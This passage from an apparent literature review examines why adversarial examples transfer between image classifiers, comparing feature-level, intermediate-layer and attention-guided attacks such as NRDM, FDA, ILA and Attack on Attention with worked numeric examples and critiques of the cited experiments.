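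This possibility complicates the case for attacking the features of the object. Wang, Guo and colleagues want to avoid "noisy" features because these differ between networks. But a feature can look like noise to a person and still be common to many networks, so an attack that avoids every such feature may give up some that would have transferred. An attention map cannot separate the shape of the dog from the grain of its fur, because it marks a region of the image that contains both.

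Stevinson and colleagues argue that a pattern's brittleness depends on whether the network represents it in a direction that overlaps with the directions that decide the class, rather than on the pattern itself.

### Features that share directions

Such overlaps are hard to avoid when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so raising one partly raises or lowers others. An attacker can exploit this interference by making many small changes that together push the model toward a wrong class.

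To study this, Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they knew every feature. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer neurons than classes, for example seven classes through two neurons. Let W be the matrix that turns inputs into these activations, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights with which the network reads classes 1 and 2 from them. For a given overall size of perturbation, the best way to raise class 2 relative to class 1 is

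δ ∝ Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

Gradient attacks produced perturbations in nearly this direction. Their cosine similarity with the formula's direction averaged 0.92 to 0.97, depending on network size, compared with about 0 for random directions. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the class with the most evidence had not changed.

Their example with three classes and two neurons shows why the arrangement matters. In both of two networks, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 the direction (0, 1). Class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) in the first network and (0.71, −0.71) in the second. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best attack on the first network changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. On the second network the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41, so half of the attack's squared length comes from changing the evidence for class 3. On the first network, this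 perturbation has only 71% of the effect of that network's own best attack of the same size.

The training data can push separate networks towards the same arrangement. Classes that are often active together tend to get directions that interfere little with each other. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of data and tested transfer between 45 pairs for each kind:

- When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to be active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.
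- When classes were active in pairs, only part of the arrangement was fixed, and 33% transferred.
- When all inputs were independent, the arrangements varied freely, and 5% transferred.

In a version with six classes, the correlation between two networks' arrangements averaged 0.92, 0.47 and 0.18, respectively. This comparison ignores rotations. The researchers prove that two networks have the same best pixel attacks if a single rotation relates both their input directions and their class weights. Such networks compute the same function, so the result is a special case of the perfect pixel transfer in Gupta's proof.

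The 5% figure is probably the most instructive. All the networks were more than 95% accurate on the task, yet attacks hardly transferred between those trained on independent inputs. Agreement on ordinary data was not enough for transfer, because the attacks activate features in combinations that such data rarely or never contain.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and trained them on CIFAR-10. The overlaps between class weights predicted how an attack would affect the uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two neurons but only 0.16 when it had ten. Accuracy with two neurons was 59%. The classes were arranged similarly across random seeds, but this part of the study tested the structure of attacks, not their transfer between networks. When they fine-tuned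 a transformer already trained on ImageNet, accuracy came close to 100% and the order of the class directions varied randomly between runs. They infer that the earlier similarity came from difficulties the networks had in common, such as telling cats from dogs. The main experiments also concern the last layer, where each direction has a known class, while many feature attacks work on middle layers, whose features have no labels.

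### Similarity as a predictor of transfer

If shared geometry causes transfer, a measure such as CKA should help an attacker choose a surrogate. Klause and Bunzel tested this on their 20 convolutional networks by comparing CKA with the success of 14 transferred attacks. They tried four kinds of correlation and found no attack for which similarity was consistently related to transfer. They found hints of a relationship for AlexNet (an early convolutional network), the VGG networks and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets or RegNets. Even these hints are doubtful, because AlexNet had some of the highest correlations, yet the success rates of the attacks made on it differed by only seven percentage points between targets. Averaging CKA only over layers at similar depths gave no better results.

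A decision tree, which predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, did better for two groups of attacks. It predicted transfer from the CKA scores and the number of layers in each network, with an error close to zero. But the success rates in these groups had a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points, so there was little variation to predict. The researchers also split the pairs of networks at random, so the same target could appear in both the training and test data. The tree may simply have learned which targets were easy to fool. It did worse for attacks whose transfer varied more, such as untargeted FGSM, whose success rate had a mean of 64% and a standard deviation of 22 points.

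Several attacks had average success rates of 92% to 94% on networks other than the surrogate, but attacks on the surrogate itself averaged only 87%. One would normally expect the reverse, so the study is weak evidence either way.

There are also good reasons to expect CKA to predict transfer poorly. CKA is symmetric, but the success rate for a pair of networks depends on which one the attacker can inspect. In Klause and Bunzel's results, small networks such as AlexNet tended to be good surrogates and large ones easy targets. CKA also compares features on clean images and does not measure how they respond when the pixels change.

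The gradient with respect to the pixels is a more direct measure. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by about the dot product of its own gradient and δ. If δ points along the surrogate's gradient, the cosine between the two gradients is the fraction of the largest possible rise that the attack achieves on the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that links transfer to this kind of alignment. However, an attacker who cannot see inside the target cannot calculate the cosine, and the approximation fails for large perturbations.

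### Adversarially trained surrogates

Each step of adversarial training finds a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. This makes the network harder to fool, but it can also make it a better surrogate for attacking other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found this in *Defense That Attacks* after adversarially training 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers.

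For the transfer test they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16, using a momentum attack that follows an attribution score instead of the plain gradient. These are the average accuracies of the targets in per cent, so a lower number means stronger transfer:

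| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Standard | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both groups of targets. The two groups are harder to compare with each other because the adversarially trained networks classified only 50% to 72% of clean pictures correctly, which partly explains why the figure of 13.2% is so low.

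Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on meaningful features that other networks also use. In their ostrich example, the attribution scores of an adversarially trained DenseNet highlight the head, body and legs, while those of the standard version are spread over the feathers and patches of background. This would fit the argument for attacking object features, but a few pictures are not enough to establish it for 36 networks. Adversarial training may also help simply by removing brittle patterns from the surrogate, so that the attack doesn't waste part of its perturbation budget on them.

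Wang, Zheng and colleagues obtained an even larger difference with a plain iterated attack. With a budget of 16, examples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks 6.2% of the time on average. Examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled the same three networks 78.3% of the time. The surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, so one cannot attribute the whole gap to adversarial training.

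They doubt that such results reveal shared weaknesses. A perturbation of 16 may damage the visible content of a picture enough to make many networks fail, even if they have little in common. Size cannot be the only reason, since the same budget achieved almost nothing with the standard ResNet-50, but a perturbation that follows the outline of an object may destroy more useful information than one that resembles noise. When they reduced the budget to 4, examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled a standard ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and examples from the standard network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, so an identical architecture was not enough for the attack to transfer. The success of feature attacks at the usual budget of 16 may also partly reflect damage that would mislead any classifier.

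Attacks transferred between adversarially trained networks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average at a budget of 4. Direct attacks on these four networks succeeded 30.2% of the time, so transfer reached roughly a fifth of the direct rate. A plain iterated attack did about as well as the method that had transferred best between standard networks (5.9%). Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks share sensitivities that even a simple attack will find. They also mapped the pixels to which each classifier's loss was most sensitive. The maps for the adversarially trained classifiers concentrated on the objects and resembled one another, while those for the standard classifiers were noisy and much less alike.

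The paper reports an average success rate of 80.4% at a budget of 4 against purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Every purifier in the test fed the same ResNet-50, so this rate does not measure transfer between classifiers.

### Transfer to hand-designed features

Some targets use features that engineers designed by hand rather than learned features. One example is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides a picture into small cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell. A conventional classifier then learns to label pictures from these numbers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) used VGG-16 to make adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on such classifiers. The main budget was 4.

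FGSM reduced the accuracy of the HOG classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. AlexNet lost 14.4%, falling from 90% to 77%. FGSM also did more damage than a ten-step iterated attack in all 32 combinations of conventional classifier and HOG settings. Hsain and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since details specific to VGG-16 may be lost in the conversion into edge counts. FGSM also used more of the perturbation budget, which may have helped.

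The size of the losses is misleading, though, because the researchers tested the classifiers on altered versions of their training images. A classifier that has memorised its training images can lose accuracy simply because the altered versions no longer match them. With the basic HOG settings, a kernel support vector machine, which can learn curved boundaries between classes, was 74.3% accurate on its clean training images and 31.0% accurate after FGSM. But its accuracy was only 33.4% in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on clean images left out of training, so nearly all of the drop after FGSM could be due to lost memorisation.

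A linear support vector machine gives better evidence. Its accuracy was 41.3% in cross-validation and 42.0% on the training images, so it had memorised very little. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 27.4%, a loss of about a third. The perturbation must have altered the edges that HOG measures, even though the features of VGG-16 and HOG have entirely different origins. An attack can therefore sometimes transfer between systems that have not learned the same features, because disturbing the edges in an image can harm any classifier that depends on them.

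## Disrupting a whole layer, and choosing which layer

The simplest feature attacks change a whole layer of the surrogate's features as much as the perturbation budget allows, without identifying which features matter. The hope is that no network can classify a picture correctly from badly damaged features.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer has three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, with the values 4, 2 and 3 for a photograph of a beagle. The logit for "beagle" is

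2f₁ − f₂

which comes to 6. Lowering f₁ by 3 cuts the logit to 0. Raising f₃ by 3 moves the features equally far but leaves the logit at 6. Lowering f₂ by 2 raises the logit to 8, because f₂ counts as evidence against a beagle, and the attack has removed it.

### Maximising the distance

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, proposed the plainest version, NRDM. If F(x) stands for the activations of one layer, the attacker maximises

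‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

within the perturbation budget. At the original image both the distance and its gradient are zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The researchers get it moving by transforming the image in the first step. They attack the seventh of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. Attacking several layers at once took much more computation and did not notably raise the success rate.

In the example, NRDM gives the same score of 9 to lowering f₁ by 3 and to raising f₃ by 3. Lowering f₂ also raises the score. Zhang and colleagues object to this because they think an attacker should strengthen the features that count against the correct class instead of destroying them along with the rest.

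Zhou, Hou and colleagues had used a distance earlier in 2018, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, but they added it to the ordinary loss J:

J(x′) + λ Σ ‖T(F(x′)) − T(F(x))‖ + η Σ |R(x′ − x)|

The first sum runs over many layers. T takes the square root of each activation's magnitude and keeps the sign, so that a few very large activations do not dominate. A change from 100 to 121 then counts the same as a change from 0 to 1. The second sum runs over the pixels, and R averages the perturbation over each pixel's 3 by 3 neighbourhood. If neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, the average is close to zero, so this term rewards smooth perturbations. Zhou and colleagues reason that convolutional filters tend to blur out finer patterns before they reach the later layers.

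With Inception v3 as the surrogate and each pixel value allowed to change by at most 16, their attack reduced the accuracy of Inception v4 from 97.6% to 22.1%. I-FGSM reduced it to 67.7% and MI-FGSM to 47.3%. Their attack may have done better partly because its perturbation is larger. It ends by moving every pixel value by the full 16 in the direction it has taken so far, while I-FGSM can change some values by less.

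Without the smoothness term, Zhou and colleagues' attack was still much stronger than I-FGSM against ordinarily trained networks. Without the feature distance, it was slightly weaker than I-FGSM against two of these networks but stronger against all the adversarially trained ones. The feature distance therefore seems to account for most of the gain against ordinarily trained networks, provided that every variant ended with the same full-size step.

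With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the full attack did no better than I-FGSM against ordinarily trained networks, but it left adversarially trained ones 8 to 19 percentage points less accurate than I-FGSM did. To explain the lack of improvement on ordinary networks, Zhou and colleagues point out that the gradient of the loss shrinks as it passes back through a deep network, so a distance measured halfway through gives a stronger signal, and that VGG-16 is too shallow to need this. That can't be the whole explanation, because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient unless the values become so small that rounding errors decide their signs. When Inception v3 was the surrogate, I-FGSM also brought that network's accuracy close to zero, so it was already raising the surrogate's loss effectively.

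### Splitting the activations at their mean

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) reconstructed images from the deep features of ordinary adversarial examples and found that the original picture was still recognisable, even though the network misclassified the examples. They designed their Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to remove this remaining information.

At each position in a layer, FDA calculates the mean activation over all channels of the clean image. It treats activations above the mean as support for the current prediction and lowers them, and it raises those below the mean. The attacker maximises

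log ‖activations that began below the mean‖ − log ‖activations that began above it‖

summed over every non-linearity in the network, that is, every place where the network applies a function such as replacing negative sums with zero.

In the running example the mean is 3. FDA lowers f₁, raises f₂ and ignores f₃, which equals the mean. These choices are right only by luck. If f₃ were 9, the mean would be 5, f₁ would be below the mean, and FDA would raise the feature that identifies the beagle. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high activation need not support the prediction and call the rule a usable approximation.

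FDA does corrupt the surrogate thoroughly. On Inception v3 with a budget of 4, the class the network originally predicted fell to an average rank of 669 among the 1,000 classes. Three iterative attacks on the output left it at average ranks between 64 and 525. FDA examples made on Inception v3 also reduced an image-captioning system's quality score from 103 to 5, compared with 47 to 49 for attacks on the output and 3 for pure noise. This is an easy test of transfer, however, because the captioning system's training started from the same Inception v3 weights.

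For transfer between separately trained classifiers, Wang, Guo and colleagues ran both attacks as baselines for their own method, FIA. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent over six other ordinarily trained networks, with a budget of 16:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37 | 44 | 33 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 47 | 57 | 53 |
| ResNet-152 | 65 | 70 | 66 |
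| VGG-16 | 84 | 74 | 79 |

Replacing the loss with a feature distance, as in NRDM, helps by 5 to 10 percentage points on three surrogates and hurts by 10 points on the fourth. Splitting the activations at the mean, as in FDA, works less well than the plain distance on every surrogate except VGG-16. The comparison may be unfair to FDA, which was designed to attack all layers, because Wang, Guo and colleagues used a single layer for every feature attack. But NRDM was run at its preferred layer in VGG-16, so a bad choice of layer cannot explain NRDM's poor result there.

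### Pushing an existing example further

An ordinary adversarial example already contains some information about which features matter, because the attacker made it by raising the loss. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, make use of this. They first run a standard attack for ten steps to get an example x′ and record how it changed the features of one layer. They then return to the clean image and run ten more steps to find a new example x″ that maximises the dot product

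(F(x″) − F(x)) · (F(x′) − F(x))

This objective rewards a large change in features, but only along the direction of the change the old example caused. The new example's change can stray from that direction if it is large enough to make up for it. Huang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is not possible in pixels, where a larger change is also more visible.

Suppose the standard attack changed the three features by (−1, 1, 0). Lowering f₁ by 3 now scores 3, raising f₃ by 3 scores 0, and lowering f₂ by 2 scores −2. The old feature changes serve as rough weights, so the method accounts for feature importance better than NRDM does, but it also repeats any errors in the standard attack.

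On CIFAR-10, with a small ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 20 steps of I-FGSM reduced the accuracy of three target models to between 44% and 59%. Replacing the last ten steps with the Intermediate Level Attack reduced it to between 28% and 36%. The surrogate's own accuracy rose from 3.3% to 7.6%, as one would expect if the method trades some fit to the surrogate for transfer. With MI-FGSM as the standard attack, the Intermediate Level Attack lowered the targets' accuracy by only a further 3 to 7 percentage points. A variant that explicitly sets the balance between size and direction gained about one more point, but Huang and colleagues had to tune it for each model.

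Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use every step of the standard attack instead of only the last. At each step they record the change in features, hₜ − h₀, and the loss lₜ. They then fit a list of weights w that predicts the loss from the features:

minimise Σ (w · (hₜ − h₀) − lₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

The new example x″ maximises w · (F(x″) − F(x)). If w is learned from only one step, it points along that step's feature change, and the method is the same as the Intermediate Level Attack.

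When λ is very large, w is proportional to the sum of the feature changes, each multiplied by the loss at that step. Suppose the features have changed by (−1, 0, 1) after one step and by (−2, 1, −1) after the next, and count the fall in the logit as the loss. The falls are 2 and 5, so the sum is (−12, 5, −3). The useless third feature has a quarter of the weight of f₁, compared with half in the last step alone, because its two changes partly cancel.

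This simple sum works almost as well as a proper fit. With VGG-19 as the surrogate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average success rate on four targets was 79.55% at the best value of λ and 79.38% as λ approached infinity. Early steps were the most useful, and both intermediate-level methods did better when they learned from ten steps of I-FGSM than from 100, even though the extra steps made the I-FGSM examples on their own transfer better in this test. Li and colleagues attribute this to the later steps, which are nearly identical to one another and fit the surrogate more closely.

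### Disruption inside the target

A higher success rate does not prove that an attack damaged the target's intermediate features. Checking this requires examining those features directly, which a researcher can do even though an attacker cannot. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*.

They trained a small classifier for each layer and class to estimate, from that layer's activations, the probability that the picture belongs to the class. Their Feature Distribution Attack uses these classifiers to make a layer's features look like those of a chosen class, such as a fire engine. The best variant maximises

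p(chosen class | F(x′)) + η · ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

The second term is the relative distance from the original features. Its weight η is only one millionth, but with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding this term raised the share of examples that ResNet-50 assigned to the chosen class from 18.1% to 30.9%, compared with 2.2% for targeted MI-FGSM. Perhaps the distance term determines the update once the probability is close to 1 and its gradient has almost vanished, since the momentum method rescales even a tiny gradient.

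For untargeted attacks, the plain distance alone did surprisingly well. It usually beat an attack that lowered the estimated probability of the correct class, and with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate it was narrowly the best method. Apparently, most large changes in a real layer harm the prediction, unlike the change to f₃ in the example.

Inkawhich and colleagues measured disruption as the change in the chosen class's estimated probability from before the attack to after it. They estimated this probability at many depths in both surrogate and target, using classifiers trained on each network's own features. Examples made with targeted MI-FGSM caused the most disruption in the surrogate's last layers but had no comparable effect at the end of the target. The most transferable feature attacks caused high disruption throughout both networks. When the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, disruption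 in some layers of the target reached about 80 percentage points. With VGG-19 it never exceeded about 40, and VGG-19 was also by far the worst surrogate for targeted attacks.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) found an even clearer contrast in a second paper, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*. Between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the momentum baseline strongly disrupted the surrogate's last few layers but had very little effect anywhere in the target.

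These measurements are the most direct support for the premise that a pixel change which disrupts features in the surrogate also disrupts them in the target. The result for the last layers adds little, because a target that hardly ever predicts the chosen class will show a low probability for it near the output. The middle layers are more informative, because there an attack that made the surrogate's features resemble those of a fire engine did the same to the target's features, which the attacker never used.

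The second paper also tested whether the attack needs both networks to be trained on the same images. The surrogate and target learned the same ten broad classes from different parts of ImageNet, so that one learned "bird" from jays and magpies and the other from robins and chickadees. An attack on five layers plus the output reached the chosen class on 63% of images, compared with 79% when both networks had the same training data, so most of its success did not depend on the individual photographs. The momentum baseline reached the chosen class on 12% and 21%, respectively.

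Using more layers mainly helped the attack reach a chosen class. In transfer between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, going from one layer to five raised targeted success from 19.4% to 38.6%, but raised the overall error rate only from 90.3% to 94.2%. Naseer and colleagues had also seen little benefit from more layers in their attack, which has no target class.

### Where in the network to attack

Huang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the layer using only the surrogate. The attacker runs the Intermediate Level Attack once for each candidate layer. For each run, the attacker divides the size of the resulting feature change by the size of the change from the standard attack at every layer in the network, then plots the ratios. Attacking a middle layer usually produces a peak in the plot. Attacking a layer near the output doesn't, because the standard attack has already pushed those features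 about as far as they will go. The attacker chooses the last layer that still gives a peak.

On CIFAR-10, with MI-FGSM as the standard attack, the rule picked the same layer as a search on the targets for three of four surrogates. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, the rule picked a late layer and the search a much earlier one. The targets' accuracy differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between these layers, so two distant layers can be almost equally good. With another standard attack, the rule's choice for GoogLeNet was up to 7 points worse. Huang and colleagues based the rule on which layers they saw transfer best to these same targets, so the agreement is not an independent test.

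Zhang and colleagues tested NAA, a later attack that weights the features, on layers from the beginning to the end of Inception v3. Attacking deep layers worked best against Inception v3 itself, but attacks on middle layers transferred best to other models. Wang, Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion for FIA, another later attack that weights the features, on Inception v3 and VGG-16.

"Middle" covers a wide range, however, as the layers that researchers have settled on show:

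| Attack | Surrogate | Depth of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| FIA and NAA | ResNet-152 | 11 of 50 residual units |
| NRDM | VGG-16 | 7 of 13 convolutional layers |
| Feature Distribution Attack | DenseNet-121 | 42 of 58 dense layers |
| Feature Distribution Attack | ResNet-50 | 12 of 16 residual units |
| Intermediate Level Attack | ResNet-18 | 6 of 8 residual units |

Part of the spread reflects different goals. Inkawhich and colleagues selected their layers for targeted success, which requires features specific enough to identify a class. When they counted any wrong answer as a success, shallower layers also produced very strong attacks. The shallowest layer they tried in ResNet-50 comes after 4 of its 16 units, which is proportionally deeper than the "middle" layer that FIA and NAA use in ResNet-152. The Intermediate Level Attack doesn't fit this explanation, because it is untargeted but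 worked best at a late layer in ResNet-18. Its ImageNet attack on Inception v3, however, used an early layer, before all the Inception modules.

### Why the most similar layers are not the best

Attacks on intermediate layers transfer better than attacks on the first or last layers, so similarity between networks does not determine the best layer to attack. Both when measured by CKA and in the neuron-matching studies, networks are most similar in their first layers and less similar in the middle. CKA similarity rises again in some final layers.

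The conflict is partly a matter of terminology, because a layer a fifth of the way into ResNet-152 may still belong to the region that networks share. Terminology does not explain why Zhang and colleagues found weaker transfer at the very first layers. They suggest that low-level features have less influence on the output. A feature can be common to every network and still be as irrelevant to the class as f₃. Inkawhich and colleagues' results partly support Zhang's explanation. Attacks on their shallowest layers made those layers resemble the chosen class, but the resemblance faded with depth. The target still made many errors, so the features did influence the output, but not in the specific way that a targeted attack needs.

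The objective may also matter. NAA and FIA compute their weights by passing a gradient back from the output, and at an early layer that gradient has come through nearly the whole surrogate. A plain distance at the same layer uses only the few layers between that layer and the input. Weighted attacks would therefore probably weaken more than distance attacks at earlier layers, though these papers did not compare the two in this way.

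Inkawhich and colleagues propose that transfer declines near the output because a network first builds features suited to the task and then processes them in a way peculiar to itself. They compared the predictions of their small classifiers with the surrogate's own output. Agreement was low at the layers that transferred best and rose sharply just after them. This fits the proposal but does not establish it, because agreement has to rise closer to the output, and a comparison within one network cannot show which of its features other networks lack.

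Huang and colleagues give a more geometric account. They estimated a shared direction for each image by finding a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks, then measured the angle between its effect on the features and the effect of the I-FGSM perturbation. The angle shrank with depth, so the I-FGSM example is a better guide in later layers. As this account predicts, replacing it with the shared perturbation helped most in early layers. The shrinking angle is less informative than it seems, though, because both perturbations fool the surrogate and so must have similar effects near its output.

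They argue that attacks on the last layers transfer less well because the surrogate's boundary between classes becomes flat there, while the boundary common to many networks remains curved. To test this, they added three layers to the end of ResNet-18, either purely linear or with non-linearities in between. Transfer fell off less steeply in the version with non-linearities. Because the experiment changes the network directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers only one small network.

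Whatever the attack's objective, choosing a deeper layer puts more of the surrogate's own filters between the pixels and the features, which gives the attack more opportunities to exploit those filters' peculiarities. CKA on clean images does not detect this. The best layer is therefore probably late enough for its features to affect the class, but early enough for other networks to react to the pixels in the same way. Testing this directly would require measuring both similarity and transfer at every layer of the same networks, which none of these papers did.

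### Tuning on the targets

Choosing a layer by how well the attack works on the target networks uses information a real attacker would not have. Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers for each surrogate and chose among them by their results. Zhou and colleagues tuned their attack's settings on separate images, but judged those settings on the same target networks used in their main results.

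Luck alone would not inflate the success rates much. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If five layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best result would exceed the true rate by a little under two points on average. The excess should be smaller than that, because all the layers were tested on the same images and their errors are therefore not independent.

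A layer that worked only against the networks used to choose it would be a more serious problem. Inkawhich and colleagues found that, for a given surrogate, the curve of success against depth had much the same shape for every target network. An attacker could therefore tune the layer on a second network of their own. In their second paper, Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers for ResNet-50 using DenseNet-121 as the only target, then reused those layers against other networks. The attack on five layers plus the output caused errors on 90.9% of images for DenseNet-121 and on 86.4% to 89.7% for three networks not used for tuning. The momentum baseline caused errors on 41% to 55% for the same four networks, so tuning explains at most a small part of the lead.

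Targeted success fell further, from 57.9% on DenseNet-121 to between 22.9% and 51.6% on the other models. Tuning may explain some of that drop, but MobileNetV2, which had the lowest figure, was also the hardest model to steer towards a chosen class for nearly every other attack in the comparison.

Tuning the layer for a new attack can also bias comparisons with older ones in its favor. MI-FGSM has no layer to choose, and Wang, Guo and colleagues ran NRDM and FDA on the layers they had selected for FIA, which may not be the best layers for an attack based on a plain distance. All the targets in these layer tests were convolutional networks, so the best layer for attacking a vision transformer may be different.

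## Attention maps as the target

An attacker can use an attention map to choose which features to damage instead of distorting a whole layer. By distorting the map on the surrogate, the attacker hopes to damage regions that other networks also rely on.

### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the usual method in *Grad-CAM*, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer. This is normally the last one, where the filters respond to parts of objects and the grid still records where each part is. Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), y the logit of the class in question, and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each channel:

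α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

This average is the channel's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together position by position, and replaces negative sums with zero:

H(i, j) = max( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j), 0 )

Suppose a photograph shows a beagle above a cat, and the layer has two channels of 2 by 2 positions. Channel 1 responds to floppy ears and channel 2 to tabby stripes. For the class "beagle", the calculation might look like this:

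| Position | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 in channel 1 and −0.4 in channel 2, so the weighted sum at the bottom right is 0.5 × 0 − 0.4 × 3 = −1.2. The final map is blank in the bottom half, even though the stripes there reduce the beagle's score.

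Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want to show where the beagle is, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes covered more than the class in question. However, the step discards information that is useful to an attacker. If the activation for stripes at the bottom right rose from 3 to 8 and the gradients stayed the same, the logit would fall by 3 but the map would not change.

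The map is also coarse. For VGG-16 it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well such maps locate objects by drawing a box around the brightest region. ImageNet's localisation test counts an answer as correct only if both the class and the box are right. VGG-16 chose the wrong class for 30.4% of the images, and the total error was 56.5%, so the box was wrong for over a third of the images it classified correctly. Some of these boxes may have enclosed only the part of the object that mattered most to the network, which would not be a problem for an attacker.

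### The Attention-guided Transfer Attack

Wu, Su and colleagues use attention to keep an attack from overfitting the surrogate. Their Attention-guided Transfer Attack gives priority to damaging the features that many architectures are likely to use. As *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) describes it, the attack derives its map from gradients with respect to neuron outputs, and its objective combines an ordinary attack loss with the change in the map:

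J(x′) + λ · D( H(x′), H(x) )

D measures the difference between the maps of the altered and original images, and λ weights this difference. As with NRDM, the difference gives the attack no direction at the original image, so the first step has to come from J.

In the example, lowering the top-left activation for ears by 1 cuts the beagle's logit by 0.6, and so does raising the bottom-right activation for stripes by 1. The two changes are equally effective for an attack on the logit alone. But the first lowers an entry of the map by 0.5 and the second leaves the map unchanged, so any positive λ favours the first. The attention term therefore makes the attack favour removing evidence for the correct class over adding evidence against it. This is an advantage only if the evidence for a class is more similar across networks than the evidence against it.

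A Grad-CAM map has one advantage over a plain feature distance. Because the map is a weighted sum of features, mixing the channels by the same invertible matrix at every position leaves it unchanged, as long as the network still computes the same function.

Wu, Su and colleagues reported that their attack beat the leading methods of the time on ImageNet classifiers, both on the surrogate and on networks the attacker could not inspect. Differentiating the attention map adds computation because the map itself contains a gradient.

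### Attack on Attention

In the same year, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) published a similar method, Attack on Attention, in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*. They compute their heat maps with SGLRP, a technique that passes relevance scores back from the output, layer by layer, until every pixel has one. They tried four ways of attacking such a map:

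- The suppress loss shrinks the total relevance in the correct class's map.
- The distract loss divides the map by its largest value and changes the result as much as possible, so only the map's shape matters.
- The boundary loss lowers the correct class's total minus the total of the runner-up, the second most probable class.
- The logarithmic boundary loss does the same with the logarithms of the two totals.

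The researchers made examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other networks. Every attack stopped once the root-mean-square change in the pixels exceeded 7 grey levels, so no loss could win simply by making a larger perturbation. Averaged over the seven targets, the success rates in per cent are:

| Loss | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.1 |
| Suppress | 48.3 |
| Distract | 48.2 |
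| Boundary | 37.8 |
| Logarithmic boundary | 54.1 |
| Logarithmic boundary plus cross-entropy | 57.4 |

Attacking only the correct class's attention map gains about 4 percentage points over cross-entropy. Losses that also involve a second class gain more, but adding that class has little to do with where the network's attention lies.

The logarithm makes a difference of 16 points. Suppose the correct class's map totals 10 and the runner-up's totals 2. The boundary loss rewards lowering the first total by 1 as much as raising the second by 1. With logarithms, raising the second is worth 0.41 and lowering the first only 0.11. The successful logarithmic version therefore probably mainly builds up evidence for a wrong class, a change that a Grad-CAM map of the correct class would not show. Chen and colleagues instead justify the logarithm on the grounds that the size of the relevance scores varies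 greatly between networks, and a ratio does not depend on it.

Their final attack is the combination in the last row, with cross-entropy weighted by 1,000 so that the two terms vary by similar amounts from image to image. It transferred better than cross-entropy alone from all five surrogates they tried. Chen and colleagues suggest that VGG-19 may have been the best surrogate because its heat maps were the clearest, but it was also the best for cross-entropy alone. With that loss, images made on VGG-19 fooled Inception v3 71.8% of the time, compared with 38.7% for images made on ResNet-50. Adding the attention loss raised these figures to 79.8% and 52.2%.

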